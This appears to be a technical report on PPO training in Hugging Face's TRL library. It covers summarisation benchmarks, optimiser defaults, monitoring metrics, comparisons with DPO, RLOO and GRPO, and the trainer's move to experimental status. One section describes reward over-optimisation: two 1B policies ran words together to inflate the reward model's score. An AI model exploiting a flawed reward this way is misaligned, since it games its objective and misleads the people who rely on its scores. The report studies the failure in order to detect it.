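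Huang and colleagues were puzzled that the reward models' accuracy was high for the labels with the lowest confidence. The 6.9B model's accuracy fell from 79.5% at confidence 1 to 58.9% at 4, then rose from 58.1% at 6 to 76.5% at 9 (there is no 5). This pattern suggests that the numbers run from a strong preference for one summary to a strong preference for the other. If so, the reward models did best on the clearest comparisons.

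The researchers evaluated the policies by having GPT-3.5 compare each model's summaries with the human-written reference summaries. They showed it each pair in random order and asked which summary better captured the post's most important points without unnecessary detail. GPT-3.5 chose the best 6.9B model's summaries nearly 80% of the time, a figure that is not an average over seeds. The 2.8B and 6.9B models also outperformed OpenAI's released 1.3B model.

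Win rates rose with model size, as in OpenAI's original work, but the policy, reward and value models all grew together, so the runs don't show how much each contributed. The larger reward models also agreed with GPT-3.5, the judge, far more often, so part of the improvement may come from training on a reward closer to the judge's preferences.

### Summary length and reward whitening

PPO's summaries were generally longer than the SFT models', and PPO's win rate increased with length. To check whether length explained the gain, Huang and colleagues compared PPO and SFT summaries with similar lengths relative to the human reference. PPO's win rate was higher at every length, so PPO had done more than make the summaries longer. The researchers could not tell whether GPT-3.5 favours length for its own sake or longer summaries really are better. The main comparison uses one seed of the 6.9B model,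 and the appendix extends it to other seeds and sizes.

Length also explains the result of the reward-whitening ablation. Models trained with whitening wrote shorter summaries and won fewer comparisons, but at equal length they performed about as well as models trained without it.

The whitening formula may explain the shorter text. It changes a token's reward from zero to $\mu(1-1/\sigma)$, which is negative if the mean is positive and the standard deviation is below 1. If every summary in a batch had 36 tokens and a final score of 3, with no KL penalty, each token before the last would receive about −0.09, so the policy would gain by stopping earlier. The experiment supports TRL's decision to leave the setting off by default, at least where a judge tends to prefer longer answers.

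Huang and colleagues also compared the trained models' summaries with what the original Pythia models would have written. The original models already ranked most of the summaries' tokens first. Training mainly changed how a summary began and whether it ended with an EOS token, so much of the ability to summarise probably came from pretraining.

### The over-optimised 1B runs

Two of the 1B runs earned a higher total reward than the others, even after the KL penalty, but GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the human ones less than 20% of the time. Their KL from the SFT model reached about 50 and 85. The policy had learned to run words together, as in "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia".

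This is over-optimisation. The policy kept raising the reward model's score after the score had stopped tracking quality. With $\beta = 0.05$, the penalty is 2.5 points of reward at a KL of 50 and 4.25 at a KL of 85. The 1B reward models' scores on ordinary summaries ranged from about −5.5 to 8.3, so exploiting a weakness in the reward model could easily raise the score by more than the penalty. A KL of 85 over at most 53 tokens means that the sampled tokens were typically about five times as likely under the policy as under the SFT model, or more if the summaries were shorter.

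The 1B reward models' low agreement with GPT-3.5 may have contributed to the collapse, but it cannot fully explain it, because other 1B runs did not collapse. Each size had only four seeds, and two failed at 1B, so any single 1B run is weak evidence about PPO's reliability.

### TRL's own benchmark

TRL's benchmark is a single run at that size. Hugging Face took the 1B SFT and reward models from the paper and trained the policy with PPOv2Trainer. The *TRL documentation* reports that GPT-4o mini compared 1,000 summaries from each model with human-written ones, and preferred the PPO model's summaries 64.7% of the time and the SFT model's 33.0%.

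The judge matters a great deal here. In June 2024, with GPT-3.5 as judge, Hugging Face reported win rates of 52.8% for a PPO checkpoint of the same name and 34.4% for the SFT model. If the checkpoint did not change in between, switching to GPT-4o mini and a new evaluation script raised PPO's result by 12 points and left the SFT model's almost unchanged. With 1,000 comparisons, sampling error is about 3 points either way, so PPO clearly beats SFT with either judge but clearly beats the human summaries only with GPT-4o mini.

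| | Huang and colleagues | TRL benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Model sizes | 1B, 2.8B, 6.9B | 1B |
| Seeds per size | 4 | 1 |
| Judge in the headline result | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o mini |
| Headline win rate | Nearly 80% (best 6.9B model) | 64.7% |
| Comparison at equal length | Yes | Not reported |
| Adam $\epsilon$ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁸ |

The 64.7% and the paper's 80% come from different model sizes and different judges, so comparing them doesn't show whether TRL's trainer is better or worse than the paper's code. The benchmark does show that the trainer can improve a 1B model substantially, but some of the gain could come from longer summaries.

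The evidence consistently suggests that the 1B experiment used a single seed. The documentation links to one checkpoint and one tracked run, and Hugging Face's *ppo_tldr* model card gives the seed as 42, TRL's default. Hugging Face had also planned a 6.9B run of 100,000 episodes, a tenth of the number in the paper, but the job lost its computing resources before it finished. The current documentation mentions only the 1B experiment.

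The benchmark probably describes an early version of the trainer. The card lists Transformers 4.40.1, a release from spring 2024, and the training curves on both the June 2024 documentation page and the current one come from runs tagged "pr-1540". The command in the current documentation uses the newer missing_eos_penalty rule, so running it probably doesn't repeat the original experiment exactly.

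### Optimiser settings that differ from the paper

The benchmark used an Adam $\epsilon$ of 10⁻⁸, a thousand times smaller than the paper's. This is TRL's default, which the published command does not change, and the model card lists the same value. The smaller value tends to make early updates larger for weights with small gradients, a risk identified in the 2023 experiments.

The effect is larger for weights with smaller gradients. If the total gradient norm is 1, a typical weight in a billion-parameter model has a gradient of about 3 × 10⁻⁵. On the first update, such a weight moves about a third further with the smaller $\epsilon$ than with the larger value, and a weight with a gradient of 10⁻⁶ moves about eleven times as far. The benchmark still succeeded, but a single run is not enough to tell whether the smaller value makes failures more common. Users can match the paper by setting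 `adam_epsilon` to 1e-5.

The default learning rate used to be a bigger problem. The benchmark command sets the rate to 3 × 10⁻⁶, which is now also the default, but in September 2025 Hugging Face still listed a default of 5 × 10⁻⁵, almost 17 times as high. Users who kept the default in those versions trained at a rate far from any that the paper or the benchmark had tested, so a failed run from that period isn't evidence against PPO until its configuration has been checked.

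### Bugs and user reports

Soon after the rewrite, according to the release notes, version 0.11.0 fixed DeepSpeed support in PPOv2Trainer and version 0.12.0 fixed the example scripts for PPO and RLOO. Version 0.11.0 also ruled out using the same model as both policy and reference. That fault was more dangerous than a broken script, which usually stops with an error, because training could appear to continue normally.

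User reports are harder to interpret. In the forum thread *PPO Training does not improve SFT model outputs*, a user of the original trainer reported identical evaluation results before and after PPO. The user's script selects ten examples, uses a batch size of one and makes one pass over each batch, so the policy had very little to learn from.

The script also loads the weights as 16-bit floating-point numbers and sets a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. Near 0.05, adjacent 16-bit values are about 3 × 10⁻⁵ apart. If the optimiser updates the 16-bit weights directly, a change of 10⁻⁵ is rounded away, so many of the larger weights never change. This could explain the identical results without any fault in PPO or TRL.

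Hugging Face's documentation cites no rerun of the benchmark by another group. The best-documented independent use of PPOTrainer in this report is the 2024 study *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting*, but it used the original trainer, so its results are not evidence about the rewrite.

### Which metrics reveal a failing run

Hugging Face calls objective/rlhf_reward, the score after the KL penalty, the ultimate objective of training and advises users to check that it keeps rising. A flat curve points to a problem, but a rising curve doesn't guarantee a healthy run, since the two over-optimised 1B runs would have done better on this check than the healthy ones.

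| Logged metric | Problem it can reveal | In an over-optimised run |
|---|---|---|
| objective/rlhf_reward, objective/scores | The policy is not learning | Rise, as in a good run |
| objective/kl | Drift from the reference model | Becomes very high |
| policy/approxkl_avg, policy/clipfrac_avg | Updates are too large | Can look normal |
| val/ratio, val/ratio_var | Token probabilities change too abruptly | Can look normal |
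| val/num_eos_tokens | Responses do not finish | Can look normal |
| Sample responses | Text is repetitive or unreadable | Show the damage directly |

policy/approxkl_avg measures the change between consecutive policies, so it can stay small while thousands of modest updates add up to a large departure from the reference model. Only objective/kl measures that total departure. RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, part of an online course on RLHF, recommends watching this curve because a very large KL usually means a bug or a broken model. A KL that stays at exactly zero is also suspicious, because either the policy is not changing or the reference model is changing with it.

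No single KL limit suits every task, because total KL grows with response length. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting* uses a cutoff of 20, which would have flagged both failed 1B runs. A total of 20 could be harmless for responses of several hundred tokens, so it helps to check the KL per token as well.

The mean probability ratio, which Hugging Face recommends keeping near 1, can stay there despite optimiser problems. In the Adam experiment it rose only from 1.005 to 1.011, while its variance grew sevenfold and the largest ratio rose from 1.23 to 1.81. Monitoring val/ratio_var and the clipped share would have revealed the problem much sooner.

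None of these numbers measures quality independently of the reward model. To assess quality independently, users have to read the sample responses, which the trainer logs ten times per run by default, and have a separate judge compare held-out responses from several checkpoints. They also need to record response length, because the trainer's documented metrics don't include it and a judge's preference for longer text can be mistaken for improvement.

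## From PPO to DPO, RLOO and GRPO, and the move to trl.experimental

Much of the trouble in a PPO run comes from parts other than the policy. The policy can exploit the reward model, the value model predicts poorly at first, and every batch needs freshly sampled responses. Between 2023 and early 2025, TRL added three trainers that drop some of these parts. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) uses no reward model, value model or sampling. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) still sample and score responses but use no value model.

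### DPO: training on the comparisons directly

Rafael Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO in 2023 from the objective that PPO pursues, the reward minus a KL penalty. For any reward $r$, the policy that maximises this objective is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

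$Z(x)$ would be hopeless to compute, since it sums over every possible response. But the reward model's loss only uses the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and there $Z(x)$ cancels. Putting the policy in training in place of $\pi^*$ gives the DPO loss:

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)$$

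The DPO loss is the reward model's loss with the implicit reward, $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, in place of a separate model's score. Training resembles supervised fine-tuning on pairs of responses and needs only the policy and the reference model.

At the start the two models are identical, so the loss is $\log 2 \approx 0.693$. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and training raises the preferred response's log-probability by 2 and lowers the rejected one's by 3. The scaled difference is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, and the loss falls to 0.474. The loss would be the same if the preferred response had fallen by 1 and the rejected one by 6. In that case the probability has gone to other responses, possibly ones that no annotator saw, and DPO training doesn't show which ones because it never samples from the policy.

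### RLOO and GRPO: a group of responses as the baseline

PPO's value model supplies an expectation against which to judge each token. RLOO and GRPO get their expectation by sampling several responses to the same prompt and comparing their rewards. For $k$ responses with rewards $R_1,\dots,R_k$, the advantages are

$$A_i^{\text{RLOO}} = R_i - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R_j, \qquad A_i^{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}$$

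Take four responses with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 1. For a response with reward 1, the other three average 1/3, so RLOO gives it an advantage of +2/3. A response with reward 0 gets −2/3. In GRPO the mean is 0.5 and the population standard deviation is also 0.5, so the advantages are +1 and −1. (With the sample standard deviation, which divides by three instead of four, they would be about ±0.87.)

Dividing by the standard deviation matters more than this example suggests. If the rewards were 0.51, 0.49, 0.49 and 0.51, RLOO's advantages would shrink to about ±0.013, while GRPO's would still be ±1. With a noisy reward model, GRPO can therefore turn a meaningless difference into a full-sized update. When all the rewards are equal, neither method learns anything from the prompt. This often happens with right-or-wrong rewards when the questions are too easy or too hard.

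RLOO and GRPO give every token in a response the same advantage, so they cannot give the three tokens of "usually, he would" different advantages, as PPO did. Arash Ahmadian and colleagues at Cohere, who proposed RLOO for language models in 2024, argued that little is lost, because RLHF starts from a model that already writes well and the gradients are therefore less noisy than PPO's design assumes. The reward model also scores only whole responses.

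RLOO treats the whole response as one action and includes the KL penalty in its reward. GRPO keeps PPO's clipped ratio for each token and, in its original form, moves the KL penalty from the reward into the loss, using the $k_3$ estimator. The objection to using $k_3$ in a reward does not apply to using it in the loss. Its gradient there pushes each token's probability up or down in proportion to $u_t - 1$, where $u_t$ is the reference model's probability divided by the policy's. In the example, $u_t - 1$ is +0.39 for the first token, which raises its probability back toward the reference model's, and −0.47 for the third, which lowers it.

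### What each method needs in memory

A rough estimate is possible from the number of parameters alone. Ordinary mixed-precision training with Adam takes about 16 bytes per parameter: two for the weight, two for its gradient, four for a more precise copy of the weight and eight for Adam's two running averages. A frozen model takes two. If every model has one billion parameters, the totals before activations (the intermediate results that a network stores for the backward pass) are:

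| | PPO | RLOO or GRPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, trained | 16 GB | 16 GB | 16 GB |
| Value model, trained | 16 GB | – | – |
| Reference model, frozen | 2 GB | 2 GB | 2 GB |
| Reward model, frozen | 2 GB | 2 GB | – |
| Total | 36 GB | 20 GB | 18 GB |

Nearly all of the memory saving comes from removing the value model. DPO needs only slightly less memory than RLOO, and GRPO with a rule-based reward needs 18 GB, the same as DPO. Without a KL penalty, GRPO does not need the reference model either, which reduces the total to 16 GB.

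The original PPOTrainer would also need about 20 GB with a reward model of this size, because its value head added almost no memory. The memory argument against PPO therefore applies mostly to using a separate, full-sized value model, which TRL adopted only with the rewrite.

### DPO against PPO

In their summarisation work, Huang and colleagues found that DPO's implicit reward predicted human choices less accurately than a reward model trained on the same data, even though the two losses have the same form. This is probably because a reward model can express its reward as a single score at the EOS token, whereas DPO has to express it through the probabilities of all the tokens. The comparison covers how well each method ranks summaries, so a policy trained with DPO could still write good ones.

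Two studies from 2024 compared policies trained with DPO and PPO. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Shusheng Xu and colleagues tested both methods on tasks from dialogue to competitive programming, and PPO did better in every case. They attributed DPO's weaker results to the problem described above, in which the policy comes to favour responses outside the preference data. But to perform well, PPO needed large batches, normalised advantages and a reference model that was slowly updated towards the policy. On one GPU, TRL's defaults provide only the normalised advantages.

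Hamish Ivison and colleagues found a smaller gap in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. PPO beat DPO by up to 2.5% in mathematics and 1.2% in general domains, while better preference data improved instruction following and truthfulness by up to 8%. That is a reasonable case for DPO if a team has limited time, since the team can accept a slightly worse algorithm and work on the data instead.

### The RLOO results of June 2024

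Hugging Face tested its RLOO trainer on the same summarisation task, with the SFT and reward models from Huang and colleagues' paper. It reported that RLOO used 50 to 70% less GPU memory than PPO and trained twice as fast at 1B parameters and up to three times as fast at 6.9B. The estimate above gives a memory saving of 44%, so the rest presumably came from activations and other memory use that it leaves out.

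Hugging Face called RLOO competitive with PPO in quality. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the 6.9B RLOO model's summaries to the human ones 78.7% of the time when RLOO used two responses per prompt. Ahmadian and colleagues had reported 74.2% with two responses and 77.9% with four. The 1B RLOO model won 40.1% of the time, compared with 21.3% for the SFT model.

GPT-4, which judged RLOO, was evidently stricter than GPT-3.5, which judged PPO, so the two methods' raw win rates are not comparable. But at 1B, RLOO gained 18.8 points over the SFT model and PPO gained 18.4. These similar gains fit the word "competitive", though 18 points may not mean the same thing with both judges.

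The announcement also described a numerical problem. TRL's RLOO trainer used PPO's clipped loss, which has the same gradient as plain REINFORCE when the probability ratio is 1. In bf16, a 16-bit number format common in training, the log-probabilities from generation and from the training pass differ slightly even when the weights are the same. The clip removed about 3% of the gradient in PPO, which compares them token by token, but 20 to 40% in RLOO, which first added them up over the response. Without mini-batches, it should have removed nothing. Taking more gradient steps on each batch hardly changed the percentage, which suggests that the cause was rounding rather than real changes in the policy.

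Hugging Face's printed example exaggerates this. It shows a response whose ratio reaches 12.19, but the calculation sums ten log-probabilities from generation and only nine from the training pass. Over the nine shared tokens, the ratio is about 0.98, which PPO would not clip. The share of clipped gradients in the actual runs is better evidence of a problem.

### GRPO against PPO on long reasoning

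GRPO became popular for training models on mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, introduced it in 2024 and used it to train its reasoning model R1. Responses in this kind of training can be thousands of tokens long, which affects whether a value model is worth using.

With $\lambda = 0.95$, a prediction error at the last token is weighted by $0.95^{n}$ at a token $n$ positions earlier. The weight is about 7% for the first token of a 53-token summary and effectively zero over 1,000 tokens. In long responses, the final reward therefore affects the training of early tokens almost entirely through the value model's predictions, and PPO fails if those predictions are bad.

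Yufeng Yuan and colleagues at ByteDance identified this decay in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025). They also found a second cause of the collapse, which is starting the value model as a copy of the reward model, as TRL's benchmark command does. The copy's predictions are too low early in a response, and a long response has many more of these early predictions than a summary. As a remedy, they trained the value model before the policy and used $\lambda = 1$ for its targets.

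A related ByteDance paper, *VAPO* (2025), gives the strongest result in favour of a value model. Starting from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, VAPO scored 60.4 on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. With the same base model, DAPO, an improved form of GRPO, had scored 50, and DeepSeek's GRPO run had scored 47. Ordinary PPO scored 5. When the value model was not trained in advance, VAPO scored 11. VAPO also borrowed several improvements from DAPO, so its ten-point lead over DAPO does not measure the value model's contribution alone.

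*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Jingcheng Hu and colleagues, 2025) used plain PPO with $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ both at 1 and no KL penalty, and reported better results than DeepSeek's 32B run in a tenth of the training steps. The two laboratories used different data, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that PPO cannot handle long reasoning. Failures are more likely to come from the settings that TRL took from work on short summaries.

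### How TRL changed

Von Werra (2026), in *trl 1.0.0*, the library's page in a mirror of the Python package index PyPI, gives the release dates:

| Release | Date | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5.0 | 2 August 2023 | Adds DPOTrainer |
| 0.9.3 | 5 June 2024 | Adds RLOOTrainer, alongside PPOv2 |
| 0.14.0 | 29 January 2025 | Adds GRPOTrainer |
| 0.24.0 | 16 October 2025 | Creates trl.experimental |
| 0.26.0 | 9 December 2025 | Moves PPOTrainer to trl.experimental.ppo |
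| 1.0.0 | 30 March 2026 | Guarantees a stable core without PPO |

The DPO release note, which the package-tracking service PyUp reproduces, presents DPO as a way to train "without having to rely on a reward model". GRPOTrainer later let users supply an ordinary Python function as the reward, an option PPO users had lost in the rewrite. In an example from Hugging Face's *Releases*, the function checks whether the correct number appears in the response. Version 0.26.0 also let the model call tools during GRPO training.

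At first, trl.experimental held new ideas, such as variants of GRPO. Within two months it also held a good part of the older library. Version 0.26.0 moved PPOTrainer there, together with the trainers for KTO, ORPO, CPO, online DPO and several other methods. Hugging Face was also removing old PPO material in this period. Version 0.24.0 dropped the training FAQ with its advice on negative KL, which the release notes call outdated, and 0.25.0 dropped the sentiment-tuning examples.

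Behrooz Azarkhalili moved PPOTrainer to trl.experimental.ppo in pull request 4482. A commit log in another pull request, by sergiopaniego (2025), dates the move to 13 November 2025. Neither the log entry nor the release notes explain it. In a separate pull request for Mergekit, a tool for merging models, Azarkhalili gave low usage and preparation for version 1.0 as the reasons, but that request does not discuss PPOTrainer. Hugging Face has published no reason specific to PPO.

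According to Hugging Face's announcement *TRL v1.0* (31 March 2026), promotion to the stable part of the library depends on "the ratio between maintenance cost and actual usage". The stable trainers then were those for SFT, DPO, reward modelling, RLOO and GRPO, along with close variants. RLOO and GRPO share large parts of their code almost line for line, which makes the pair easier to maintain. The announcement also includes a short history of the field, in which PPO's set of models once looked standard, DPO made some of them optional, and GRPO replaced learned reward models with programs that check answers.

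### What experimental status means for users

According to Hugging Face's *Experimental* page, anything in trl.experimental may change or disappear in any release, even a patch release, without a deprecation period. Maintainers may leave bugs unfixed, and the page advises against production use unless the user can update code quickly. Anyone who depends on PPOTrainer should pin the TRL version and reread the source before upgrading. These precautions matter more for PPO than for most code because a changed default can alter a run without causing an error.

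Trainers can also move from experimental to stable. The 1.0 announcement listed KTO and some distillation methods, but not PPO, as candidates for promotion. By version 1.11.0, both KTOTrainer and a distillation trainer were stable. The trainer list by von Werra and colleagues from the time of 1.11.0 still marks PPOTrainer as experimental. Version 1.12.0 has since appeared on PyPI.

PPOTrainer also lacks support for vLLM, an engine that generates text much faster than the ordinary transformers library. This matters because generation takes up a large part of any run that samples its own responses. The version 1 list by von Werra and colleagues shows vLLM support in the other five online trainers, including three experimental ones. A speed comparison between PPO and GRPO in TRL would therefore partly reflect the difference in generation engines. One drawback of vLLM is that its probabilities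 differ slightly from those of the training code, and TRL version 0.23.0 added a correction for this to GRPO.

### Usage, and PPO in other libraries

The number of people who still use PPOTrainer is not public. TRL now sends an anonymous message containing the trainer's class name each time someone creates a trainer. According to Hugging Face's *Usage Stats Collection*, the maintainers use these data to decide which trainers to invest in and which to deprecate, but the page gives no totals. The page's example version number is 1.5.0, so the collection may have begun after PPO moved to `trl.experimental`.

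The other available numbers are poor substitutes. TRL had about three million downloads a month in March 2026, but that figure covers every trainer and includes automated installations. Hugging Face's PPO page links to all Hub models tagged "ppo" and "trl", but a count of those would mix the original trainer with the rewrite and omit private models.

Other libraries continue to offer PPO. Hugging Face's comparison lists it for OpenRLHF and verl, both built for large-scale reinforcement learning, and for OAT and torchtune. Developers have tested verl with models of up to 671 billion parameters, far larger than any in TRL's PPO benchmark. PPO's demotion in TRL thus reflects its maintainers' priorities and does not show that the field has abandoned the algorithm. The users most exposed to the change may not know that they depend on TRL. LLaMA-Factory, a fine-tuning tool with 69,000 GitHub stars,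 runs PPO, its only reinforcement learning method, through TRL.
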